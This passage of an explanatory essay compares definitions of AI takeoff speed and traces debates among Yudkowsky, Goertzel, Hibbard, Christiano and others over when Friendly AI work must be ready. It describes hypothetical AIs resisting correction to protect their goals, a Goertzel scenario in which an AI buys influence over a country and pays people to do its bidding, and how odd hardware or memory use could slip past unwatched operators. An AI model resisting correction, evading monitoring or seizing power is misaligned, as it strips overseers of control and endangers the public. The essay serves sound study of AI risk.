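The glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* defines a hard takeoff as a mind going from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence" in days or hours. This definition doesn't require the AI to improve itself. If programmers turned a human-level AI into a superintelligence over a weekend, that would be a hard takeoff by the glossary's definition but not by the August message's.

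A table near the start of the book contrasts what a cautious futurist and a cautious designer of Friendly AI should assume. The futurist should expect a slow takeoff, which takes months or years to reach transhumanity, while the designer should prepare for a hard takeoff, which takes weeks or hours to reach superintelligence. A three-week takeoff would therefore count as hard in the table but be too slow to meet the glossary's definition. The table's two timescales also have different endpoints, since an AI could be somewhat more intelligent than people, and so transhuman, long before it was superintelligent.

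In another row of the table, the futurist assumes that self-improvement is slow and needs human assistance or work in the real world, while the designer assumes that it is rapid and self-directed. Speed and independence go together in both columns, so they are easy to mistake for one property. Yudkowsky probably saw little practical difference between his two definitions, because he thought an "ultrarapid takeoff" was the most likely outcome. If every AI that could improve itself without help did so in days, the two definitions would nearly always cover the same cases.

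But Yudkowsky had already allowed for an exception in 1998, when he argued that a seed AI advances in snaps and bottlenecks. He granted that the AI might be slow enough for people to watch a "snap" in slow motion. Each gain would still be enough to produce the next, however long that took.

### How self-improvement could take decades

According to the LessWrong wiki, a takeoff might be soft because the AI's learning algorithm demands too much of its hardware, or because the AI has to learn from events that unfold in real time. Suppose an AI designs better versions of itself, but can only tell whether a new version has better judgement by letting it run a business for four years. It could test ten versions in forty years. If each were twice as capable as the last, the tenth would be about a thousand times as capable as the original, and no person would have had to help.

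Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had a similar reason for expecting years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. In *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he argued that using intelligence well takes many fine value judgements, which come only from experience. A superintelligent machine might learn faster than a person but also have more to learn, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones. Hibbard also expected difficult technical problems that people might have to solve, so he was not forecasting a self-sustaining takeoff. But his argument about experience applies equally to an AI that improves itself without human help.

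An AI might also choose to go slowly. Afifi-Sabet, in *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, reports Ben Goertzel's view that a human-level AI could lead to a radically superhuman one within a few years, unless it slowed its own development "out of its own conservatism". Even if an AI works as fast as it can, each doubling of its ability may take longer than the last, as in the research model with an *r* of 0.7.

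### Definitions that go by time

LessWrong's wiki defines a takeoff as an AI's progress from some threshold, often the human level, to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and a hard one lasts minutes, days or months. In both, the AI improves itself. The article on intelligence explosions at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, distinguishes a hard takeoff from a soft one "only by the speed" with which the AI reaches its physical limits. By this definition, a takeoff that lasts forty years is soft, however little help the AI needs.

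According to LessWrong, those who would prefer a soft takeoff include Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, and the roboticist Hans Moravec. They thought it would be safer and easier to engineer.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three categories, which the research group AI Impacts summarises as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, which can include a period before the crossover when people still drive most of the improvement. The guide *Superintelligence 6* divides his argument for a quick takeoff into two stages, from human level to the crossover and from the crossover to superintelligence, each lasting minutes to years. According to the guide, the most controversial step is the claim in the first stage that if the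 effort going into an AI is high compared with the difficulty of improving it, then either growth becomes explosive or the crossover is close. If this claim is wrong, people could keep driving the improvement of human-level AI for much longer than a few years.

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, puts the start of takeoff earlier, when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Takeoff ends when AI can readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that AI is capable of the tasks and that there are enough computers to run a copy in place of every person who does them. If chips were scarce, takeoff by this definition could continue for years after a single AI could do everything a person can.

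The forecast also depends on which tasks are counted. Assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that the takeoff would last less than a year. When he counted only tasks in AI research, the chance fell to about 10%. He expected AI to automate a good deal of its own research before it could do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy, so much of the research takeoff would already be over by then.

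The AI Futures Project forecasts the time between milestones such as an Automated Coder and artificial superintelligence (ASI). It can do this for any pair of milestones without deciding how short a takeoff must be to count as hard.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output rather than intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an upheaval, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

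| Definition | Start | End | Time | Who drives the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, August 2001 | AI begins a climb that needs no significant help | Well past human intelligence | None given | The AI |
| Yudkowsky, glossary | Prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence | Strong transhumanity or superintelligence | Hard: days or hours | Anyone |
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Slow: decades or centuries. Moderate: months or years. Fast: minutes to days | Anyone; mainly the AI after the crossover |
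| LessWrong | A threshold, often the human level | Superintelligence that can control civilisation's fate | Soft: years or decades. Hard: minutes, days or months | The AI |
| Christiano | No fixed start | First one-year doubling of world output | Slow if a four-year doubling comes first | Anyone |
| Davidson | AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can readily automate 100% | The time between them | People and AI |
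| AI Futures Project | A milestone such as Automated Coder | A later milestone such as ASI | The time between them | Anyone |

### Four invented cases

The differences are easier to see in examples. Each of these begins with an AI close to the human level.

- **The forty-year climb.** The AI improves itself without help and becomes superintelligent after forty years.
- **The people-led leap.** Researchers turn the AI into a superintelligence in two years. It helps them, but would make no progress alone.
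- **The twelve-day burst.** The AI improves itself without help for twelve days, then stalls just below the human level.
- **The three-week climb.** The AI improves itself without help and becomes superintelligent in three weeks.

For the AI Futures Project's row, suppose that each AI has just become an Automated Coder when the case begins.

| Definition | Forty-year climb | People-led leap | Twelve-day burst | Three-week climb |
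|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, August 2001 | Hard | Not hard | Not hard | Hard |
| Yudkowsky, glossary | Not hard | Not hard | Not hard | Not hard, but close |
| Bostrom | Slow | Moderate | Not a completed takeoff | Between fast and moderate |
| LessWrong | Soft | Soft by its length, but not self-improvement | Not a completed takeoff | Hard |
| Christiano | Probably slow | Depends on the economy | No answer yet | Depends on the economy |
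| Davidson | Could end early in the climb | Could end early in the leap | Not complete | Probably longer than three weeks |
| AI Futures Project | 40 years to ASI | Two years to ASI | ASI not reached | Three weeks to ASI |

The August definition groups the forty-year climb with the three-week climb, although people would have far more time to respond to the first. Bostrom's categories separate those two, but they would group the people-led leap with a two-year climb that happened without human help.

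Davidson's count could end early in the forty-year climb, because AI could do every human task long before it was superintelligent. In the quickest case, the count would probably last more than three weeks. An AI near the human level could already do far more than 20% of cognitive tasks, so the count would have started well before the climb.

The three-week climb would count as part of a slow takeoff by Christiano's test if weaker AIs had already doubled the economy over the previous four years. The forty-year climb would probably be part of a slow takeoff too, since the AI would have decades to affect the economy. But if the AI's owners kept it sealed in a laboratory until the end, and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast.

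None of the definitions counts the twelve-day burst as a completed takeoff. But on the eleventh day it might look exactly like the three-week climb, so anyone judging by duration would still have to forecast how it will end.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises the disagreement about takeoff that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed on Discord on 14 September 2021. Christiano expected AI investment and capabilities to increase continuously, so that the world would already look "pretty crazy" by the time AI matched people's general abilities. Yudkowsky expected the arrival of such an AI to be more like a phase change, as when water boils.

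Christiano mainly argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse version of general AI would have almost as big an impact. Weaker systems should therefore cause most of the upheaval before stronger ones arrive. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern. He also argues that if a strong AI can improve itself quickly, a weaker one should already have been improving itself more slowly.

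Christiano considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky points out that a small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans led to a huge difference in ability, so a small improvement to an AI might do the same. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability. Developers will try to make every early AI useful, so they should not miss such a large gain.

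This reply works well for skills that developers can measure and train. It is weaker if general AI depends on an ability that nobody knows how to train for and that would make an AI's other abilities much more valuable. Christiano put the chance of a takeoff that was fast by his own test at about 30%.

The labels "slow" and "fast" leave out much of the disagreement. Christiano's slow takeoff means that AI has larger effects *earlier*, before anyone has built a superintelligence. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how these earlier effects could also bring superintelligence sooner. Early systems such as Codex, which writes code, speed up AI research a little. Better systems speed it up more, and near-human ones do most of the research. In a fast takeoff, AI remains far below the human level until somebody has a key insight.

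Suppose that in a gradual takeoff, AI starts to speed up research next year and superintelligence arrives in eight years. In a sudden takeoff, AI gives researchers little help for fifteen years, and then a breakthrough leads to superintelligence in a month. The "slow" takeoff reaches superintelligence about seven years sooner. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that people have wasted a great deal of time talking past each other because of the word "slow", and that it will probably confuse policymakers next. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, with "soft" and "hard" as acceptable alternatives.

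Christiano's slow takeoff can also be fast once it is under way. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can do any work people do, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much, which takes the total from two to four times human output.

Four years before that year began, AI produced only 1/81 as much as people. Over those four years the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The takeoff is therefore slow, even though AI went from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced half as much as people. The total would have risen by only about half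 in the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast, though few people living through the two cases would call one slow and the other fast.

### Speed and continuity

A continuous change has no sudden jumps, but it can still be very fast. *What are the differences between a singularity* lists fast versus slow and continuous versus discontinuous as related distinctions, and notes that a takeoff can be continuous but eventually become very fast. If the AI in the three-week climb doubled its ability every two days, it would end up about 1,400 times as capable as it began, but it would gain only about 1.5% each hour, with no jumps. If a discovery instead doubled an AI's ability overnight and the next doubling took thirty years, the takeoff would be discontinuous and slow.

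The jump Yudkowsky expected once an AI understood AI theory might not be sudden. A reader commenting on his 2008 post *Hard takeoff* objected that he seemed to think an AI would be mostly "written in the code". If an AI's ability comes mainly from training, a better theory may do little for it until it has trained again, and the jump might become a few months of steady improvement. The AI might still need no help from people during those months.

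The speed of a takeoff also depends on whether it means how quickly AI improves or how quickly its impact on the world grows, a distinction made in the slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* If a company kept the AI from the three-week climb on isolated computers for a year, its abilities would have taken off in three weeks, but its impact would barely have begun. Christiano's test measures only impact, while Davidson's thresholds are about what AI could readily do, whether or not anyone uses it.

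The speed of a takeoff is also weak evidence of who is driving it. In the slides' model, AI improves partly by attracting investment and making hardware cheaper. If AI improved very rapidly while people remained essential to that part of the loop, the takeoff would be fast but not hard in the August sense.

### Goertzel's semihard takeoff

Goertzel distinguished hard from soft takeoff more by cause than by time. In May 2003 he divided the participants on SL4 into two camps, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his own. One camp thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, through "a radical insight in AI design" and a favourable course of self-improvement in one particular system. The other expected people to approach true AI gradually, which would leave room for safeguards such as regulation and careful peer review. This division anticipates much of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky,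 who also disagreed about whether a single system would suddenly pull ahead.

Goertzel expected something in between, a "semi-hard" takeoff, and added that this "doesn't really bring much reassurance". He later explained the term in *Semihard Takeoff* (Goertzel, 2014). By then he was using "hard takeoff" to mean a very fast intelligence explosion, such as one that takes five minutes. He thought this unlikely because somebody watching the AI would probably notice if it ordered a lot of hardware or used the network or its memory in strange ways.

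One commenter on the post doubted this. Developers often run large AI systems for months, and nobody watches them constantly, ready to shut them down. A change in memory use could just as well be routine housekeeping by the software. Some developers might also want the AI to take off and would leave it running.

In a semihard takeoff, an AI goes from slightly below human intelligence to far above it in a few years, with people and institutions involved throughout. Goertzel imagined an AI that makes a fortune on the financial markets and buys influence over a small country, such as Azerbaijan. There it pays and educates people to do its bidding while it works to improve its own intelligence. Other governments are unwilling to risk a war over a peaceful country that is getting rich.

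By the August definition, this is a hard takeoff lasting several years if the AI designs its own improvements and would continue without the people it hired. If it needs its human researchers, it is not in a hard takeoff, even though it pays and directs them. Goertzel's description allows either case. He also remarked that an AI that took five years to go from toddler to adult level, and another five to become superhuman, would be going "FOOM" on the timescale of human history.

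### Which definition is more useful for forecasting

One argument for defining takeoff speed by time is that economists already estimate world output every year. Christiano's test can also give an answer in advance, which the August definition cannot. Once output has doubled in four years, people know the takeoff is slow before the first one-year doubling. The test is much less useful if the takeoff is fast, because people would learn this only after the economy had doubled in a year. Output may also lag behind AI's abilities, so a dangerous AI could exist before the figures showed anything unusual.

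The speed of a takeoff also determines what people can do in response. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people in a gradual takeoff would see that something enormous was happening before the situation became desperate. They could test AIs slightly below human level and get governments involved, and they would not need to have everything right beforehand. But a gradual takeoff would also spread through the usual channels and be as muddled and hard to control as most things are.

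*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it. This is plausible because researchers would then have the relevant systems in front of them. If so, a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is incomplete without an estimate of how long the takeoff will last. A three-week takeoff that starts in ten years would be much worse than a visible two-year takeoff that starts in eight, even though superintelligence would arrive at about the same time in both cases.

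Hibbard made a political version of this argument. He thought science fiction had prepared the public to fear intelligent machines, and people would demand regulation as soon as machines began to surprise them. Regulation would only work if the Singularity came slowly enough for governments to act, and it would matter much less whether people or machines were doing the research.

But time is of little use to people who cannot act. Goertzel thought it would be infeasible to get rid of a human-level AI once it had embedded itself in society, even if it then took years to become much more intelligent. While an AI still depends on people, they can refuse to help it, but they may also misuse it. Goertzel worried most about the stage when an AI is near the human level and has to bargain with people, because some of them will want things that are destructive to others. A forecaster who knows only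 that a takeoff will last two years cannot say how long the AI will depend on people.

Knowing whether people or AI drive the improvement also helps in estimating its speed. The Alignment Forum describes a hard takeoff as progress that shifts to the timescale of transistors rather than human neurons. Once no essential step requires a person, human speed no longer limits the process, though slow experiments or scarce chips still may. A forecaster would then have good reason to expect an acceleration that a figure for average duration could easily hide.

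No published statistic shows how much the work of improving an AI still depends on humans, and the tests for this can disagree. An estimate of the time available is therefore more useful for emergency planning if planners can have only one of the two. But a laboratory that expects superintelligence in two years should also try to find out whether the work would stop if its researchers resigned. If it would, they could still halt it by walking out, even at the end of the two years; otherwise, they would need to be able to shut the AI down.

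## When Friendliness has to be ready

An AI that improves itself without help could pass human intelligence before anyone has made it benevolent. Yudkowsky therefore followed his August definition by saying that the AI's builders should have finished the work on Friendliness by the time a hard takeoff starts. Since nobody can know beforehand when a takeoff will start, he also set earlier deadlines for parts of the work, some in the same message and some in *Creating Friendly AI*.

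### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* divides the work into three problems. "Content" is building an AI that makes a particular decision correctly, "acquisition" is building one that can learn what is Friendly, and "structure" is building one that wants to learn it.

Suppose a hospital's AI has to decide whether to wake a patient for a routine test. With the right content, it decides correctly. With the ability to acquire Friendliness, it can work out the right decision from the nurses' corrections. With the right structure, it treats a correction as evidence about what its goal should have been. An AI without that structure might understand what the nurses want without adopting it as a goal. It might even resist correction, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones.

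Yudkowsky thought only the structural problem was unique to Friendly AI. Learning is probably harder in absolute terms, but anyone who builds an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness must already have solved it. Designing the structure is also a finite task, while the content can keep growing without limit. He compared this to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is specified by a fixed amount of genetic information but stores a lifetime of memories.

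He thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, which a good structure would let the AI repair. The most basic part of that structure, which he called "external reference semantics", makes the AI treat its current goals as a guess about something outside itself, and its programmers' statements as evidence about it. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI should learn that the programmer meant something by the keystrokes and that the keystrokes can be wrong. Later parts let the AI notice when a programmer has reasoned badly, and consider that its whole goal system may be badly designed.

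An AI with all this machinery is structurally complete, even if it has learned little. Yudkowsky thought programmers could reach this point in stage I, while the AI was still very limited.

### The deadlines of 2001

| Deadline | What must be ready |
|---|---|
| One step before the AI's further growth requires a structural feature | That feature, in commercial projects that seriously expect to go beyond human intelligence |
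| When a hard takeoff is even "remotely possible" | Enough detail for the AI to know where to look for more information if a takeoff begins, and to do nothing hasty until things settle |
| Before the AI drops into machine code or shows significant creativity in modelling itself, whichever comes first | Structural completeness |
| Before a hard takeoff starts | All the work on Friendliness |
| The same date, if the work is unfinished | A controlled ascent subgoal (a goal of slowing down so that people can catch up), a programmed version of it where applicable, and structural completeness if at all possible |

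The "one step in advance" rule was a concession to companies, which might have little time or money for Friendliness. They could also limit themselves to the 10% of Friendliness content that provided 90% of the benefit. Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity Institute to work two or more steps ahead and give its AI as much Friendliness as a mind of that intelligence could use or store for later.

When each step is due depends on what the AI can do. An AI needs external reference semantics once it can resist changes to its goals and realise that such changes would conflict with them. By the time it has any real general intelligence, it should also understand where its programmers' moral beliefs come from and have shown that it can question its own design.

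In the August message, structural completeness is compulsory before the drop into machine code but only desirable in the fallback for a hard takeoff. These requirements seem inconsistent, but they probably differ because a takeoff might begin in stage I or early in stage II, before the structural deadline. The builders would then have to manage with whatever they had.

### The argument for early work

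Yudkowsky's case for these deadlines rests on three premises:

- The point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and on how well the AI can rewrite its own code. It does not depend on how Friendly the AI is.
- People cannot correct a serious error in an AI's goals once it is far more intelligent than they are.
- Nobody knows which abilities an AI needs for a hard takeoff, so nobody can name a missing one and conclude that the AI is safe.

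If all three are true, a takeoff could begin before an AI's Friendliness was finished, and the builders could not finish it afterwards. They should therefore start with the structure, which lets the AI keep learning and correcting its goals by itself.

In Yudkowsky's account, more computing power reduces the skill needed to build an AI, because cruder methods start to work. It does not obviously make Friendliness easier, since that depends on understanding. Waiting as computing power grows would therefore let less skilled people build an AI, and a takeoff could start from a less intelligent AI that understood less of what its programmers had tried to teach it. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first became feasible.

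This premise is most plausible when builders add Friendliness to a design that works without it. If an AI needed the same machinery to learn facts and to learn Friendliness, it could hardly become capable of takeoff without that machinery. But this would protect only the project that used the design, since a rival could leave Friendliness out.

The premise about correction still allows an AI above human intelligence to change its goals. Yudkowsky described a "Bayesian Boundary", past which an AI can predict whatever its programmers would say, so hearing them say it adds almost no information. If the AI cares about their reasons, it will already have acted on their advice, and otherwise repeating the advice won't help. Errors in content can still disappear after that point, but only because the AI's structure leads it to remove them.

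The speed of the takeoff determines how much this matters for a timetable. In a forty-year climb, people might have decades to find mistakes before the AI reached the boundary. Yudkowsky's advice was to plan for a climb of weeks or hours, in which nobody can shut the AI down. He compared this with building a toll bridge, where a cautious investor assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, mostly fifteen-ton trucks.

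Too much caution can also keep an engineer from building anything. Yudkowsky admitted that if an AI was stupid enough when it took off, he was not sure any programming or training could create structures that would survive the takeoff. Early structural work is therefore least reliable if an AI takes off at a very low level of intelligence, which is also when that work seems most urgent.

### Eurisko and the atmosphere

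The third premise, about missing abilities, is an argument from ignorance. It is a good reason not to treat the chance of an early takeoff as zero, but it doesn't show that the chance is large. On its own, it could apply to almost any program that changes itself.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched on Eurisko. It was a new kind of system, and nobody yet knew that such methods would lead nowhere. The only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. If one had occurred, nothing in the design would have guided what the program did next.

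Yudkowsky compared this with the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Before the first test, in July 1945, the physicists allegedly put the chance at three in a million. In 1946 three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, wrote a paper with calculations showing that a self-sustaining reaction in the air was impossible. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had ever considered Eurisko a risk, which he found disturbing.

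Such small chances could be worth a paper because so many lives are at stake. With six billion people alive in 2001, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 18,000 expected deaths. If Eurisko had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone in 1980, the expected deaths would be four or five. That would justify some days of work on safeguards, though probably not giving up the research. But the one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and nobody has a way to calculate the true chance.

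The main weakness of the comparison is that physicists could work out how much energy a reaction in the air would release and lose, while Lenat had no equations for how many useful heuristics each new heuristic would lead to. He could only find out by running the program. Even now, Eurisko's failure to take off is evidence about Eurisko and similar programs, but doesn't prove a general limit.

Lenat could still have begun with short runs and checked each one before allowing a longer one. Such precautions take little effort and do not require a theory of Friendliness, but they would have helped only if a takeoff was slow enough for him to catch it at one of the checks.

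### One project under both readings

The deadlines would be very different if a hard takeoff began with an AI's first change to its own code, a usage Yudkowsky rejected. In a hypothetical project, for example, the AI might first edit its own code in year 1 but not begin improving itself without significant help until year 7.

| Year | Event | Due if the first self-edit starts the takeoff | Due under the 2001 definition |
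|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One heuristic rewrites another | All the work on Friendliness | Preparations, if a takeoff is remotely possible |
| 4 | The AI begins to model itself creatively | Everything is overdue | Structural completeness |
| 5 | The AI drops into machine code | Everything is overdue | Nothing new |
| 7 | The AI no longer needs significant help | Everything is overdue | All the work on Friendliness, or the fallback |
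| 8 | The AI is well past human intelligence | Too late | Too late |

In year 1 the AI has no concept of a person, let alone of what is good for one, so nobody could finish teaching it Friendliness by then. A team that accepted this deadline would have to abandon the project or pretend to have met it. The 2001 definition gives the team six more years to build the structure and then teach an AI that is increasingly able to understand.

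However, the team doesn't know that it has six years. If the climb began in year 3, the year 4 deadline for structural completeness would be too late, and the AI would take off with only its early preparations. Yudkowsky's rule about remote possibilities covers this case. The rule can require work as early as the rejected usage does, but much less of it.

If the year-7 climb stalls below human intelligence, the final deadline never arrives, but the team would still have been right to prepare for it.

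### Build first or solve Friendliness first

Ben Goertzel thought researchers would learn what they needed from working systems. In an essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) distinguished values by how early a programmer can build them in. An AI can measure from the start whether it is creating new patterns or preserving old ones, but it can't value human happiness until it knows what happiness is. Goertzel thought it would have to learn that from experience.

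Programmers can't connect happiness to an AI's goals until the AI has learned the concept. By then, it will probably have a complicated mind that people find hard to change, so programmers may be unable to make the connection safely. Goertzel proposed building in abstract values early and training the AI in the others, by giving it pleasure when the people around it are happy. He expected the abstract values to survive self-modification better than the others.

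Goertzel used this to criticise Yudkowsky's design, which made Friendliness to humans the AI's top goal. He considered that goal too specific and too unnatural for a machine to keep as it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky expected an AI that wanted to be Friendly to preserve its Friendliness as it changed itself. Goertzel acknowledged that no theory existed to settle the matter. He thought the goal was extremely likely to drift, while Yudkowsky apparently thought this was fairly unlikely.

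Eight years later Goertzel objected to the whole order of work. In an essay on the site of the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He proposed to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and form a theory from the results. People could then decide together whether to go on to a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other technologies. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.)

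This plan works only if the toddlers and maids cannot take off. Goertzel granted that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely before an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, a level he expected AI to reach gradually. That level of intelligence was, in effect, the missing ability that Yudkowsky said nobody could name. Yudkowsky had guessed that a takeoff would come significantly before human-equivalent intelligence, so the two disagreed about both the safety and the usefulness of the experiments.

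The record so far supports Goertzel on the safety of early experiments. Researchers have spent years studying AI systems that write code and help to build their successors, and none has begun a hard takeoff. But lessons from these systems may not hold for a much more intelligent one. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe in advance, since practical AIs would be partly unpredictable and nobody could define "safety" precisely enough to prove it.

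Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented in 2008 on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI. He thought a small group that insisted on solving the harder problem first, using fewer of the available methods, was unlikely to finish first or to affect the future.

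Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in arriving faster unless the plan leads somewhere good. Yudkowsky answered that research on Friendliness is research on general AI with the unstable designs ruled out. He did not think doing the right thing was a module that could be added to a finished AI.

This answers Legg's point about design better than his point about the race. If Friendliness rules out most designs, researchers have to think about it while they choose one. But a rival who ignores it has more designs to choose from and may win. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming effort of the rest of the AI. By that estimate, a careful team might need eleven years if a careless one needed ten. If the careful team needs thirty, its solution will probably come too late unless the others wait or adopt it.

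In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a colleague argued for working on imperfect safety measures as well. As an illustration, they compared a 10% chance of complete safety with a 40% chance of 40% safety. On those figures, the imperfect plan succeeds 16% of the time and the perfect one 10%. They accepted that a theory-first approach would be right if a hard takeoff was certain to follow the first general AIs very quickly, but thought nobody knew that it would.

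Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was an illusion. If each self-modification had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be 63% after a million modifications and over 99.99% after ten million. Keeping the total below 10% over a billion modifications would require a chance of about one in ten billion each time. He thought this might be possible because computer chips are so predictable, but only if the AI's designers had built it with that problem in mind.

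The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the chance staying the same. If the chance starts at 1% and halves with every modification, the total never reaches 2%. An AI that gets better at checking its own changes might behave like this. One whose early errors damage its ability to check would do much worse than Yudkowsky's example. The risk therefore depends on whether self-improvement also improves the AI's ability to preserve its goals, which in turn depends on what the AI wants to preserve.

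### Values for the meantime

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) objected that Yudkowsky's design left the AI without clear values for most of its development. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness required the AI to know most humans well enough to separate what they all share from what varies between them, and then to build its morality mainly from the shared part. Only a superintelligence could do this, and it would need a great deal of learning first. Yudkowsky left the values that would guide this learning to "programmers".

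The objection is about timing as much as content. A team could meet the structural deadline by building an AI that would eventually work out what Friendliness was, but still have no precise standard for how the AI should behave until then. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to make profit or military power the standard instead.

*Creating Friendly AI* contains a partial answer. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to follow a simpler rule while it worked toward its final morality. It would avoid causing people pain, death or alteration against their will, and would try to fulfil their requests. But the programmers would have to interpret words in the rule such as "involuntary", so it is not the rigorous standard Hibbard wanted.

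Hibbard preferred to reward an AI for human happiness from the beginning. He thought existing or near-future software could recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, so the AI would have a usable measure before it understood any moral language. Yudkowsky (2004) warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI that learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard's values are ready sooner, but a measure that works for a weak AI may fail badly when a powerful one maximises it.

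Hibbard also wanted laws to require safe values, but on a different deadline. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* he wrote that regulation would do more harm than good while AI research was still far from real intelligence. This timetable depended on the slow takeoff he expected. Yudkowsky expected any rules that Congress passed on AI to be completely unworkable, and relied on the brightest researchers to handle Friendliness. Hibbard replied that trusting individuals' good intentions has proved dangerous in the past.

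Even people who take the risk seriously can doubt how much it helps to begin early. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he would like to see more tools for making AI development safer, but admitted that no one knew how long it would be before they might be needed. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell replied that this was his issue, since a tool built for the wrong kind of AI might have to be rebuilt.

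### What Yudkowsky abandoned

Yudkowsky soon gave up much of the 2001 design. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI proposals he had made in 1997 and realised how dangerous they were. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build the AI he wanted. He has since told readers to regard anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

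In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced the account of Friendliness that Hibbard had criticised. The earlier design would have settled the most basic level of fairness by something like a majority vote on what all humans share. Yudkowsky now wanted the AI to act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. A strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. When people's wishes were too unclear to predict, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down in an orderly way rather than guess.

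His view of the difficulty changed too. In 2001 he had hoped that with a good structure, mistakes in content would be small risks, and that even an informal teacher might succeed. By 2004 he separated the problem of keeping a goal stable through self-modification, which he called relatively straightforward in theory, from "the hard part" of designing a goal that does not automatically wipe out humanity.

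He still concluded that people must solve the problem before the AI can improve without them. He also became more definite that adding computing power would not solve it, writing in 2004 that it "helps not at all" on Friendly AI.

### The first critical try

Researchers now usually say "alignment" where Yudkowsky said "Friendliness". Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that alignment has to work on the first critical try. The critical try is the first AI powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Developers can build, test and correct many weaker AIs before it.

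This updated version of the 2001 premise about correction no longer requires the AI to rewrite its own code, since a developer could train the critical AI by ordinary methods. Soares and Yudkowsky compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often cannot repair in flight. Tests on weak AIs are like the ground tests, and they differ from real conditions in at least one important way, because a weak AI has no opportunity to take over.

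The main alternative is to have AI do much of the alignment research as it becomes more capable. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but it disbanded the team a year later. In such plans, people align an AI that is not yet very dangerous, then use many copies of it to work out how to align a slightly more capable one. They repeat this process, with no step much larger than the last. The "first critical try" would then come after many similar tries that people survived.

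Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too intelligent to trust with it. They accept that weaker AIs may help people study what goes on inside a model, but doubt that this is enough. If an AI proposes a method that humans could not have found, humans may also be unable to tell whether it works. A good reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof. But nobody yet knows how to write "this AI will remain aligned when it is much more powerful" in a form that a computer can check.

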